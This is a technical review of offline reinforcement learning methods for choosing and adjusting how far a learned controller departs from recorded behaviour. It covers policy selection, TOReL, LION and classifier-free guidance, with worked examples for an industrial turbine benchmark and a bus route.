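Fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate, and Paine and colleagues ran it with 256 combinations of them per task. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) states that there is no apparent reason why choosing the evaluator's settings should be easier than the original problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution, a test that compares candidate value functions in pairs by how badly they violate the equation that a correct one satisfies. But the test's guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

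### Selection can be as hard as evaluation

Since selection needs only the best policy and not its exact return, one might hope that it needs less data than evaluation. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in the worst case it doesn't. Their proof turns any selector into an evaluator. Suppose an engineer has a selector that always picks a nearly best policy, and wants to know the return of a policy π:

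1. Add an imaginary decision before the machine starts. One option pays a fixed reward r and ends the run. The other starts the machine.
2. Make two candidate policies. One takes the payment, and the other starts the machine and follows π.
3. Give the selector both candidates, the original records and some invented records of the imaginary decision, whose outcomes the engineer already knows.
4. If the selector picks the payment, π's return is at most r, plus a small tolerance. If it picks π, the return is at least r, minus the same tolerance.
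5. Move r to the middle of the remaining range and ask again.

If returns lie between 0 and 16, the engineer might try r = 8, 12, 10 and 11, and the four results would narrow the range to a width of 1. The engineer could therefore turn a selector that needed few records into an evaluator that also needed few. But with A possible actions, H steps and a tolerance of ε, the number of recorded runs needed for evaluation can grow at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. For two actions and 20 steps, the numerator alone is about 520,000.

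It is hard to choose the setting from recorded data when the system is a chain of states, only the last state gives a reward, and the behaviour policy seldom takes the actions that lead to it. Two such systems can differ in that last reward and still produce almost identical records.

Many real problems are easier. If all the candidates perform equally well, any choice is right. Fitted Q-evaluation also needs far fewer records if they cover what every candidate would do and the model of the value function is flexible enough to fit it. Policies at low λ stay near the data, but those at high λ may not, so a range of settings will often meet the coverage condition only in part. An engineer could compare only the settings whose policies stay in well-recorded conditions, but would then miss any gains from the other settings.

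### Checking value functions for consistency

Liu and colleagues also propose Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), which needs less data under stricter conditions. For an optimal policy, the value of a state and action should equal, on average, the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. The *Bellman error* is the mean squared deviation from this equality. IBES picks the candidate whose value function has the smallest Bellman error.

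Chance makes this error hard to measure. Suppose an action leads to a total of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the value function correctly estimates the average as 5. Each recorded total differs from this estimate by 5, so the squared differences average 25 even though the function has no error. IBES fits a second function that uses the state and action to predict the signed difference. In this example the differences are +5 and −5 equally often, so the best prediction is 0 and the estimated Bellman error is also 0.

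The main advantage is that this second fit is an ordinary regression with fixed targets, so its network size can be chosen using held-out records. This isn't possible for fitted Q-evaluation. In four versions of two classic control problems, IBES often led to better choices than fitted Q-evaluation when data were scarce.

IBES requires that the records cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates, and that at least one candidate's value function be nearly correct. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a value function that is 100 times too large everywhere. It ranks actions perfectly, but its Bellman error is so large that IBES would select a noisy but roughly correct function instead, even with unlimited data. A plant usually can't verify the second condition, and if mediocre operators produced the records, there's a good chance it fails at every λ.

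Fitted Q-evaluation and IBES tend to fail in different ways, so Liu and colleagues combined them. They used fitted Q-evaluation to pick ten policies and IBES to choose one of the ten, which worked consistently well on the control problems. They then tested the methods on standard datasets from two Atari games, where the candidate policies differed in training time and in the strength of a penalty that discourages overrated actions. On these games, neither fitted Q-evaluation nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random.

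### SOReL and TOReL

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a much stronger case for automation. They present two methods: SOReL, which trains its own policy and predicts that policy's return, and TOReL, which chooses settings for existing algorithms. Both start by fitting an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded data. For the robot tasks, they trained ten networks and kept the eight most accurate.

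Fellows and colleagues judge an ensemble by two quantities. *Model error* is the squared difference between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth, and they estimate this error from held-out records. *Disagreement* is the spread of the members' predictions around their average. When scaled for noise, the two add up to what they call the posterior information loss. They choose the ensemble's settings to make this sum small while keeping its two parts roughly equal.

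A small example shows why the balance condition matters. Suppose the true next reading is 11. The three members of one ensemble predict 9.9, 10 and 10.1, and those of another predict 8.8, 10 and 11.2. Both ensembles average 10, so both have a squared error of 1. Their disagreements are 0.007 and 0.96. The sum alone favours the first ensemble, whose members agree closely on a wrong value. The balance condition favours the second because its disagreement is close to its squared error.

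TOReL then trains a policy at each setting, runs it in models drawn from the ensemble, and takes the median return. It selects the setting with the highest median. If the algorithm being tested doesn't use a dynamics model, TOReL uses the ensemble only to compare the trained policies.

Fellows and colleagues prove a link between the information loss and the regret of an ideal version of SOReL:

regret ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ))).

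Here R is the largest possible regret and I is the information loss under the policy that maximizes it. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.97, a loss of 0.001 still allows a regret of 0.36R, and a loss of 0.01 allows any regret up to R. The bound also depends on the models' accuracy in every situation a policy might reach, but held-out records test them only in situations the old controller reached. Fellows and colleagues accept that predictions are biased when coverage is poor, and expect rising disagreement between the models to give a warning. That should often work, but networks trained on the same records can also make the same wrong prediction.

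SOReL's predictions were much more accurate than those of fitted Q-evaluation. Its average error was 120 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, compared with 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, and 70 on Hopper, compared with 550. The Half-Cheetah figures leave out the smaller data sets on which model error and disagreement failed to match. Leaving them out is reasonable because an engineer would see the mismatch before deployment, but SOReL therefore sometimes gives no usable prediction. Fellows and colleagues also built these data sets to include poor, medium and expert behaviour, a range that few plants will have in their records.

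### What TOReL got right and wrong

Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL on 28 tuning tasks, each pairing one of four algorithms with a data set. On 18 of them, predicted and true returns had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5. TOReL did best with ReBRAC, achieving such a correlation on seven of eight data sets. The ReBRAC result matters most for λ because the settings varied in ReBRAC were weights on staying close to the recorded actions. The next table gives the correlations for ReBRAC on the five data sets where they also tried older evaluators.

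| Data set | TOReL | Fitted Q-evaluation | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.44 |
| Hopper | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Walker2d | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Pen | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.66 |
| Hammer | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.66 |

TOReL was the most consistent of the three, although fitted Q-evaluation did slightly better on Walker2d and Pen. The older evaluators also benefited indirectly from live trials, which earlier work had used to tune their settings.

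Of the ten tasks without a strong positive correlation, six used an algorithm called IQL. The correlations in these six were weak, between 0 and 0.32, though each task compared only nine settings, so even a moderate correlation could easily have missed statistical significance. Two more tasks used MOPO, and one used ReBRAC on Hammer. In the tenth, which used MOReL on the Walker2d data, the correlation was −0.53 and statistically significant, so settings with higher predicted returns tended to do worse.

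A weak correlation doesn't always lead to a bad choice, since the top-ranked setting may still be good or the settings may all perform about the same. But an engineer who has only the records can't compute the correlation, because that requires the true returns. The engineer would know that the method worked on 18 of 28 benchmark tasks, but not whether the plant is more like those 18 or the other 10. That is a reason to start below the recommended λ and watch how the plant responds.

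Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL with a bandit algorithm that tunes ReBRAC through live trials. To match TOReL's choice, the bandit needed 5,000 additional samples on Hammer, 7,700 on Pen, 16,000 on Half-Cheetah and 36,000 on Hopper. On Walker2d, it did not match TOReL within its budget. If each sample is one control step and a turbine controller acts every five seconds, 5,000 to 36,000 samples would take between 7 and 50 hours. A plant could spare that much time, so avoiding live trials matters mainly if bad settings do damage during those hours, or if their effects on wear take longer to appear.

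All of these tests took place in simulators. The tuning experiments had no repeats, because the roughly 2,000 runs already took a lot of compute. The results are better evidence for using TOReL to propose a λ than for deploying its choice unmonitored on a machine with hidden wear.

### Would a better evaluator already be part of training?

The results in Paine and colleagues' paper count against the argument by Swazinna and colleagues that a better evaluator belongs in training. Paine and colleagues' evaluator used the same data and kind of update as training but still removed much of the overestimation, so even two estimators fitted to the same records don't share all their errors. If engineers moved that evaluator into training, policies would exploit its errors too, and it would lose much of its value as a check.

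TOReL is a second counterexample. Its ensemble could also be used for training, as SOReL uses one. But Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised algorithms can outperform SOReL on standard benchmarks, where the data is narrow. The ensemble can therefore help to choose between policies from an algorithm that trains better without it.

The argument is still partly right, because choosing the highest score is also a form of optimisation. In the earlier example, where errors had a standard deviation of 3, the best-scoring of twenty equally good options looked 5.6 better than it was. With five options, it would look 3.5 better. Comparing a handful of λ values exploits an evaluator's errors much less than training a network against it does, but searching hundreds of combinations of settings brings back some of the problem.

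### A shortlist for a bus route

*From Observation to Intervention* applies the workflow to bus route 34 in Chengdu, which has 43 stops. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch up, and a controller can space them out by holding some at stops. The historical data contained no holding, so the researchers treated unusually long trips between stops as if the bus had been held. They trained policies with many settings on 50 simulated morning peaks without holding. They then scored each policy by the average value its own critic gave at the end of training, without fitting a separate evaluator.

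The scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the returns in a simulator based on data from the route. The policies formed two distinct clusters, those that had learned something useful and those that had failed, and much of the correlation came from separating the two. The critics underestimated returns, probably because the records consisted mostly of poor service. Critics usually overestimate returns, so other systems may not be able to rely on the training critic in the same way. The method also has no penalty for departing from past behaviour, so the study tests the workflow but not the choice of λ.

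The researchers suggest shortlisting the five highest-scoring policies, running them on different days and keeping the best. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (2026) describes a related approach that uses a fixed amount of live interaction to both compare and improve policies. In the bus simulator, the five shortlisted policies performed as follows:

| Variation in the gap between buses (seconds) | Average holding time (seconds) |
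|---|---|
| 125 | 15 |
| 111 | 18 |
| 117 | 17 |
| 98 | 28 |
| 113 | 44 |

The shortlist contained a policy almost as good as the one with the highest return in the whole set, which had a variation of 96 seconds and a holding time of 28. The policy that holds buses for 44 seconds is a poor choice, because two others give more regular service with less waiting. The remaining four trade regular service against delays for passengers already on board. The reward puts a fixed weight on that trade-off, but a transit agency that sees these numbers might reasonably prefer 111 seconds of variation with 18 seconds of holding to 98 with 28.

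## Training one policy that accepts any setting

A shortlist gives the user a few fixed policies to choose from. In 2022, Swazinna and colleagues introduced LION (Learning in Interactive Offline Environments), a method for training one policy that the user can adjust over a continuous range. This is possible because the policy's network takes λ as an input along with the state of the machine.

### How LION trains the policy

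For the industrial benchmark, training works as follows:

1. Fit a small network β that predicts the recorded action from the state. This is ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. Fit four dynamics models. Each one reads the last 30 steps and learns to predict the next 50.
3. Take a starting state from the records and draw a random λ between 0 and 1.
4. Run the new policy π for 100 steps inside the models, giving it the same λ at every step. Each model predicts a reward and a next state. Keep the lowest of the four rewards, and continue from the state that the same model predicted.
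5. At each step, also compute the squared difference between π's action and β's.
6. Adjust π to improve a score that combines the rewards and the differences, then return to step 3.

The clone and the dynamics models stay fixed from step 3 onwards. In Swazinna's thesis, each of 1,000 updates used 200 starting states, so the policy trained on 200,000 runs generated by the dynamics models before it controlled the simulator.

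Training looks for the policy with the lowest loss, where

loss = −∑ γᵗ × [λ × eₜ − (1 − λ) × pₜ] + η × ∑ [a − π(s, 0)]².

Here eₜ is the lowest predicted reward at step t, and pₜ is the squared difference between the policy's action and the clone's. The first sum runs over the imagined steps and, apart from the minus sign, is the familiar trade-off between estimated return and distance. The second sum runs over recorded states s and actions a, and η sets its weight.

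The network has to learn how the best action changes with λ. Suppose, in a one-step example, that the operators' action is 0 and the models predict a reward equal to the new action a, which can't exceed 1. The best action maximises λa − (1 − λ)a², which gives a = λ/(2(1 − λ)) until a reaches its limit at λ = 2/3. The best action is 0.125 at λ = 0.2 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5. LION learns this whole curve, rather than the single point a conventional method would learn, because the loss for each imagined run uses the same λ that the network received as input.

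Using the lowest of the four models' reward predictions penalizes actions on which the models disagree. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 3, the lowest will average about 3.1 below the mean. This penalty doesn't depend on λ, so even at λ = 1 the policy has some incentive to avoid actions whose rewards are uncertain.

The second sum is included because imitation inside the models was not enough. Imagined runs drift into states that never appear in the records, where a policy can match the clone without following the operators' real behaviour. Without the second sum, the policy at λ = 0 often failed to reproduce past behaviour accurately. Swazinna and colleagues set η to 0.1 without tuning it, and other positive values made little difference.

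Swazinna and colleagues drew λ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution instead of the simpler uniform one. Its density is proportional to λ^(−0.9) × (1 − λ)^(−0.9), so about three quarters of the draws fall within 0.05 of either end, compared with a tenth of uniform draws. When they drew λ uniformly, the policy at λ = 0 performed noticeably differently from the old controller, and behaviour at the two ends became more alike. Larger networks didn't solve the problem. Swazinna suspects that a network trained mostly on middle values becomes biased towards them. Behaviour between the ends seems to need fewer examples, since the network can interpolate.

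Swazinna and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, moving a point around a 10 × 10 square. The old controller sent the point to (2.5, 2.5) or (7.5, 7.5), whichever was closer, while the reward peaked at (3, 6). LION trained on 1,000 recorded steps, about a tenth of them random. At λ = 0 it sent the point to the same two targets, and little changed up to about 0.3. By about 0.75 it sent the point to the lower target from everywhere, because that target is closer to the peak. Between there and λ = 1, the destination moved gradually to the peak. Different changes therefore appeared at different values of λ, as in the earlier example of the turbine with two possible changes.

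### Sixteen sets of records

The main test used 16 data sets from the industrial benchmark, each with 100,000 steps. Three controllers generated them:

- The *bad* controller pushes velocity, gain and shift towards 100, where rewards are deliberately poor.
- The *mediocre* controller aims for 25 on all three but overshoots, because one full action moves gain by 10. From a gain of 28 it drops to 18, then climbs back to 28, and so on.
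- The *optimised* controller stands in for an expert operator. It follows a simple formula that Swazinna and colleagues took from a genetic algorithm, which had searched for it using models trained on well-explored data.

Each controller produced five data sets, with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of its actions replaced by random ones. The sixteenth data set contains only random actions.

A full description of the machine's state would take 20 variables, but a controller sees only six. Earlier work found that a learner may need up to 30 past steps, or 180 numbers, to make up for the missing information. The data sets are easier than a real plant in that the load stays at 70 throughout, so the results don't show how well an adjustable policy performs when demand changes.

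### What happened as λ rose

Swazinna and colleagues trained LION on each data set and measured its return in the simulator at many values of λ. As λ increased, the return on most data sets rose to a single peak and then fell. LION's actions moved steadily further from the old controller's over the whole range. At the best λ, LION matched or beat all nine earlier methods on 13 of the 16 data sets and came close to the best of them on the other three.

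The best λ depended on how much the records covered. When the data came from a mediocre or optimised controller that never explored, LION did well only near λ = 0 and deteriorated steeply as λ rose. When the data came from a bad controller that never explored, LION improved as λ rose, because almost any change was an improvement. When 80 percent of the actions were random, the best results were near λ = 1. A fixed default would have worked well on some of these data sets and badly on others.

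The earlier methods all used fixed settings, and they did very well on some data sets and very badly on others. WSBC, an earlier method from the same group, was the best on many data sets, but it scored −243 on the mediocre records with 60 percent random actions, where the original controller scored −75. CQL, which deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions, was the best earlier method on the optimised records with 80 percent random actions. On the bad records with 20 percent random actions, it scored −292, while three other methods scored between −110 and −130. If one of these policies performs badly, the user can only remove it. With LION, the user could lower λ, and if the policy imitates the original controller well, performance would return to roughly that controller's level.

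The dynamics models also affect how far a user can safely raise λ. On the optimised records with 40 percent random actions, LION's return declined only slightly towards λ = 1. When Swazinna used the average of the four predicted rewards instead of the lowest, the return dropped sharply at about λ = 0.5. With a single model, it dropped at about 0.3. A value of λ that works with one set of models may therefore be too high with another, even for the same turbine and records. An engineer who refits the models should not assume that the old λ still works.

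Swazinna also tested LION on three simulated robots, where the curves were less regular. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the return had two peaks, with a drop of about 25 percent between them. A user who stopped at the first drop could miss the better peak. Swazinna suggests that Walker2D's movements were harder to predict and that its six-dimensional actions made it harder to interpolate between settings. The turbine has three action dimensions, but a real plant may have many more. Distance still rose steadily with λ on all three robots, so λ reliably controlled closeness even where it was less useful for predicting performance.

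### Why not train many policies?

Training one adjustable policy is faster than training a separate policy for each of several settings and letting the user switch between them. LION's policy took about 45 minutes to train on an ordinary processor, so 21 separate policies would take almost 16 hours, even if they shared the same dynamics models. A user might also want a setting between two of those that the separate policies cover.

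Inconsistency between separately trained policies is a bigger problem. Swazinna and colleagues trained MOPO, the method that penalises uncertain predictions, on three of the data sets with penalty weights from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. Performance zigzagged from one weight to the next. Two networks trained separately can learn very different solutions even if their goals are almost the same. A single network uses the same internal weights for every λ, which encourages similar behaviour at neighbouring settings.

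Although MOPO's results zigzagged from one setting to the next, several of its settings outperformed LION at every λ on two of the three data sets, according to Swazinna's thesis. LION's advantage there was that a user could find its good settings by changing λ in small steps. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training a separate policy for each setting, because MOPO also differs from LION in its penalty and its use of a value function. A cleaner test would train a separate policy on LION's objective at each λ.

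Smooth changes between settings matter less when an algorithm chooses the setting. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ranks a pool of policies with different degrees of optimism in trial runs and keeps the best few. A program then picks one for each state, based on the rewards each has earned so far. Because the program scores each policy separately, it can use a good one even if policies with similar degrees of optimism are bad.

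Alternatively, the user can request a return. RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning) trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The user can then ask for the old performance or something better. RvS needs neither a dynamics model nor a value function, but it learned few distinct behaviours on the three data sets that Swazinna and colleagues used for MOPO, because the recorded returns varied little.

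A requested return is also a poor substitute for a limit on distance from the data. If the user asks for a higher return than the records contain, the network has to extrapolate. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that RvS doesn't stay near the data in this situation, and added a penalty that encourages it to.

### Adding a value function

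LION estimates a policy's return by adding up predicted rewards, so it can't take account of anything that happens after the imagined run ends. A value function could. Swazinna and colleagues therefore built an adjustable version of TD3+BC, the value-based method with an imitation term, and called it λ-TD3+BC. Both its policy and its value function take λ as an input, and its policy maximises

λ × α × Q(s, π(s, λ), λ)/q̄ − (1 − λ) × (π(s, λ) − a)²,

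where q̄ is the average size of the Q values and α is a fixed weight.

On the industrial benchmark, each trained policy behaved almost identically at every λ, so the user had no control over it, although some of the policies performed quite well. Swazinna and colleagues suspect that unstable training is the cause. LION finishes training its models before policy training begins, but here the policy and the value function keep changing in response to each other while both learn the effect of λ.

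Instability could arise even without an adjustable setting. *SelfBC* (2024) found that loosening the constraint in ordinary TD3+BC destabilised training and often made the policy collapse. The Beta distribution would make λ-TD3+BC especially vulnerable to this, since almost two fifths of the λ values drawn from it are above 0.95, where the imitation term has little weight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same method worked better on the robots. On Hopper and Walker2D, higher λ tended to take the policy further from past behaviour, and some settings outperformed ordinary TD3+BC. Swazinna proposes that the industrial benchmark's heavy noise made the difference but leaves the question open.

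Later methods have made adjustable value-based policies work, although none of them simply repairs λ-TD3+BC. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, also feed the policy a randomly drawn setting, which can be written b. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, giving each one a weight of

exp(b × (Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where V(s) is the estimated value of the state, so the bracket measures how much better the action looks than usual. Suppose one recorded action scores +1 on this measure and another scores −1. At b = 0 they count equally. At b = 1 the better action counts about 7 times as much, and at b = 3 about 400 times.

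This may be more stable than λ-TD3+BC because offline training pulls the policy only towards recorded actions, however high b is, and because the value function doesn't take b as an input. But training only towards recorded actions also means that even the highest b gives selective imitation rather than free optimisation. That limit might suit a turbine with narrow records.

Wang and colleagues then let a second network choose b for each state while the policy continues to learn on the live system. Across 15 simulated robot data sets, this raised the total scores of two existing algorithms, IQL from 1,147 to 1,250 and AWAC from 773 to 959. On nine of the data sets, IQL scored a total of 772 with chosen values of b and 731 with random values, which suggests that the value of b affected performance. These scores don't show whether a person could steer a finished policy this way, because they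 were measured after live learning and an algorithm chose b.

*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) makes the value function itself adjustable, with a setting δ that controls how cautious the estimates are. Ideally, the estimate for an action is the highest number that the true value will reach or exceed with probability at least 1 − δ, so a small δ gives a low, safe estimate. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate, so unlike λ-TD3+BC it needs no separate policy network.

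Hong and colleagues tested this method on 17 Atari games, with an algorithm adjusting δ during play. When trained on records of weak play, the method scored 78 with an adjustable δ, up from 65 with a fixed one. On two other kinds of records, the gains were only 3 to 4 points, well within the margin of error. The method chooses from a fixed list of actions, as on a joystick, and they left continuous controls like a turbine's to future work. Its most cautious setting also isn't defined as imitation, so the operator would lose the familiar starting point at λ = 0.

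*Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (Weber, Swazinna and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group as LION, describes a policy that takes the goals behind its reward as an input, so users can rebalance them while the system runs. An owner who wants to give wear more weight could enter that preference directly. With LION, the owner would have to hope that some value of λ produced the right balance.

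### How far the results can be trusted

No human users took part in LION's experiments. The researchers measured returns across the whole range of λ and picked the best setting afterwards. This shows that a good setting existed, and the smooth curves make it plausible that a user could find it. But a user tuning a real turbine would see only noisy returns from the settings tried so far, and the turbine would perform poorly whenever they tried a bad one.

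The comparison with earlier methods also favours LION, because LION could be judged at its best λ on each data set while the others kept their standard settings. Swazinna explains that trying many settings for every method would have taken too much computing time. But MOPO did well at some of its non-standard settings, which suggests that several of the earlier methods would have done better if they had also been judged at their best settings. The result on 13 of 16 data sets is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of an adjustable policy than for LION's way of training one.

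Long-term effects are harder to handle. At γ = 0.97, steps after the hundredth carry only about 5 percent of the total weight, so LION loses little by ignoring them. An operator concerned with slow wear might use γ = 0.999, which would give those later steps about 90 percent of the weight. The imagined runs would have to last about 3,000 steps to reduce the ignored share to 5 percent. Because the dynamics models take their own predictions as input, small errors can grow at every step. An error that grew by 1 percent per step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 9 trillion times as large after 3,000. Real errors don't grow so regularly, but Swazinna and colleagues acknowledge that even the best models eventually fail over long periods.

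Imitation can also go wrong if the operators were inconsistent. Suppose that, in the same state, one shift raises gain by half a unit and another lowers it by half a unit. A clone trained on squared error will predict the average and leave gain alone, which neither shift did. Operators who set λ = 0 would then get an unfamiliar controller. Swazinna and colleagues list data from mixed operators as a possible difficulty but didn't encounter the problem in their experiments, where a single rule, with or without random actions, produced each data set.

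### Checks before deployment

A builder can test the policy at λ = 0 by comparing its actions, and those of the clone β, with recorded actions held out of training. If both miss the recorded actions by a similar amount, the operators may have been inconsistent, or β may be too simple. If only the policy misses, the problem is in policy training, and a larger η or more draws of λ near 0 might help. Swazinna and colleagues used all their data to train β and the policy, so a builder following their method has to set some aside first for a fair test. It is best to set aside whole runs, because neighbouring steps share most of their 30-step history. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler's published code includes scripts that plot how η and the Beta distribution affect the match at λ = 0.

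Small mistakes in individual actions can add up over a run, so matching those actions isn't enough. The builder should also run the policy at λ = 0 inside the dynamics models, starting from held-out states, and check whether velocity, gain and shift stay in the ranges the operators used. If they don't, replaying the operators' recorded actions through the same models will help show whether the problem comes from the policy or the models.

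The builder can also easily check whether λ has any effect by feeding recorded states to the policy at 21 values of λ and measuring how far its actions are from the clone's. If the distance barely changes, λ has little effect, as with λ-TD3+BC on the industrial benchmark. If the distance jumps, say between 0.60 and 0.65, the user will need smaller steps there, or the builder can block values above 0.60. Repeating the test on policies trained from different random starting points will show whether the jump is specific to one training run.

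These tests can't identify the best λ, but disagreement between the dynamics models can help the builder choose an upper limit. If the four models' reward predictions start to diverge at λ = 0.7, a cap below 0.7 is a sensible precaution for the first weeks of operation. The operator still needs to watch the turbine at settings below the cap, in case all four models make the same error.

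## Adjusting a policy after training by guidance or by mixing

LION's network has to learn the effect of λ during training. Other methods train ordinary policies and combine their outputs while the system runs, so a builder can sometimes add the control to a policy that already exists. Most of them use the same formula:

new policy(a | s) ∝ reference(a | s) × f(s, a)ʷ.

Here reference(a | s) is the probability that a reference policy, often a clone of past behaviour, takes action a in state s. The factor f is larger for better actions. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The user can change the power w at any time without retraining.

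Suppose that in one state the turbine's operators left gain alone 60 percent of the time, lowered it slightly 30 percent of the time and lowered it a lot 10 percent of the time, and that f is 1, 2 and 4 for these actions.

| w | Leave alone | Lower slightly | Lower a lot | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.3% | 47.1% | 0.57 |
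| 5 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 90.9% | 1.88 |

At w = 0 the new policy is the reference, and as w rises its probability concentrates on the best action. An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero at every w, however large its f. This would protect the turbine from wholly unfamiliar actions if the clone gave them exactly zero probability, but clones for continuous controls rarely do.

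### The link to a penalty on distance

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* in the last column measures how far the new policy is from the reference. For one state it is

KL = ∑ new(a) × ln(new(a) / reference(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy takes an action that the reference never takes.

Now let A(s, a) be the *advantage*, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the reference policy's average in that state, and let f = exp(A). For a single decision, the product formula then gives exactly the policy that maximises

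expected advantage − β × KL,

where β = 1/w. (LION used the letter β for its clone; here it is the weight of the penalty.) The factors 1, 2 and 4 correspond to advantages of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, up to a constant that makes no difference. With β = 1, the policy in the row w = 1 scores 0.47, compared with 0.35 for w = 0 and 0.33 for w = 2.

Raising w therefore has the same effect as retraining with a weaker penalty. In terms of the familiar score, λ × advantage − (1 − λ) × distance, w equals λ/(1 − λ). A λ of 0.5 gives w = 1, and a λ of 0.8 gives w = 4. Free optimisation (λ = 1) corresponds to an infinite w.

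*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park et al., 2025) proves that the new policy performs at least as well as the reference at any w, provided f never falls as the advantage rises. The proof assumes exact advantages, which a plant with narrow records doesn't have. It also compares each policy only with the reference, so a higher w may do worse than a lower one.

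### CFGRL

Frans and colleagues' method, CFGRL, uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators. Its policy is a *flow network*, which turns random noise into an action in small steps by predicting the direction of each step.

1. Fit a value function to the records. Label each recorded action 1 if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
2. Blend a recorded action with random noise in a random proportion. Train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, given the state, the blend and the label.
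3. Hide the label in a tenth of the examples, so that the same network also learns to imitate all the recorded actions.
4. At run time, start from noise. At each step compute the direction without a label, v₀, and with the label 1, v₁. Then move in the direction (1 − w) × v₀ + w × v₁.

The network imitates all recorded actions at w = 0 and only those labelled 1 at w = 1. When w is above 1, it exaggerates the difference between the two outputs, v₀ and v₁. If v₀ is 0.2 and v₁ is 0.5, then w = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1, well above both.

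Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL on 17 simulated tasks against four other ways of getting a policy from the same value function. CFGRL had the highest success rate on 11 tasks, tied for the highest on two, and was beaten on the other four. The next table shows examples of each result.

| Task | CFGRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, "square" task, proficient operators | 50% | 16% |
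| Four-legged robot playing football | 42% | 32% |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 45% | 45% |
| Moving a single cube | 46% | 57% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with teleporters | 19% | 38% |
| Point moving through a large maze | 75% | 98% |

Many of these differences are uncertain because each average covers only four training runs. The 75 percent in the last row has a standard deviation of 43, which fits three runs that always succeeded and one that always failed.

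The saving in training is clearer. Frans and colleagues tried five values of w, from 1 to 3, on a single trained network, while a comparable sweep for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an older method, needs a separate training run for each value. Returns rose with w up to a point and then diverged, so the user still has to find that point.

A variant for tasks with a goal needs no value function, so it can't favor actions because their values are overestimated. The network learns to imitate recorded actions with and without knowing which state the run later reached, and w amplifies the effect of specifying that state as the goal. With w fixed at 3 rather than 1, success rose from 4 to 30 percent in a giant point maze and from 13 to 37 percent at moving one cube from camera images, but fell from 10 to 7 percent with two cubes. The variant suits a turbine only if the operator can describe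 the aim as a state to reach.

### Why w is a poor measure of caution

With a yes/no label, f is either 1 or 0, and raising it to any power w above zero leaves it unchanged, so the ideal policy is the same for every such w. It takes the recorded actions with non-negative advantage, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that changing w could still improve performance in practice.

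This is probably because the network applies the label to actions that are still noisy. Early in the process, one noisy action might have a 60 percent chance of ending up good and another a 90 percent chance. Squaring these gives 36 and 81 percent, so a higher w favours the second more strongly. A large w also magnifies any error in the difference between v₁ and v₀.

An operator who treats w as a measure of caution could therefore be misled. In the KL formula, doubling w halves the penalty on departures on any machine, but no such rule holds with the yes/no label. The label also discards the size of the advantage, so a recorded action with an estimated gain of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gain of 5. Most people would expect a cautious setting to accept a departure only when the gain is large, but CFGRL can't distinguish large gains from small ones unless the builder replaces the label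 with a graded factor, which Frans and colleagues mention as an option.

*π*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot-control model trained with similar labels, notes that a high w can also push actions to the corners of their range and make the robot aggressive. For the turbine, that could mean the largest permitted changes to velocity, gain and shift at once. The model's developers found it easier to adjust the advantage an action needs to get the label. That threshold has a clearer meaning, but changing it requires relabelling the data and retraining.

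A critic, meaning a learned value function, can supply a graded factor at run time. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, train a flow network only to imitate and train a critic separately. While the network forms an action, their method pushes it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, with a strength the user sets. The critic was trained only on finished actions, so the method first predicts the finished action. If the half-formed action is 0.2, its direction is 0.6 and half the process remains, the prediction is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the method computes which direction from 0.5 raises the critic's estimate.

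This method beat earlier run-time methods on simulated tasks and was competitive with the best methods that optimise during training. But Zhou and colleagues report that the rough guess works better than completing the process exactly, because it ties the action less closely to the data. The push therefore doesn't keep actions as close to the data as the KL formula suggests, and it moves them towards those the critic overrates.

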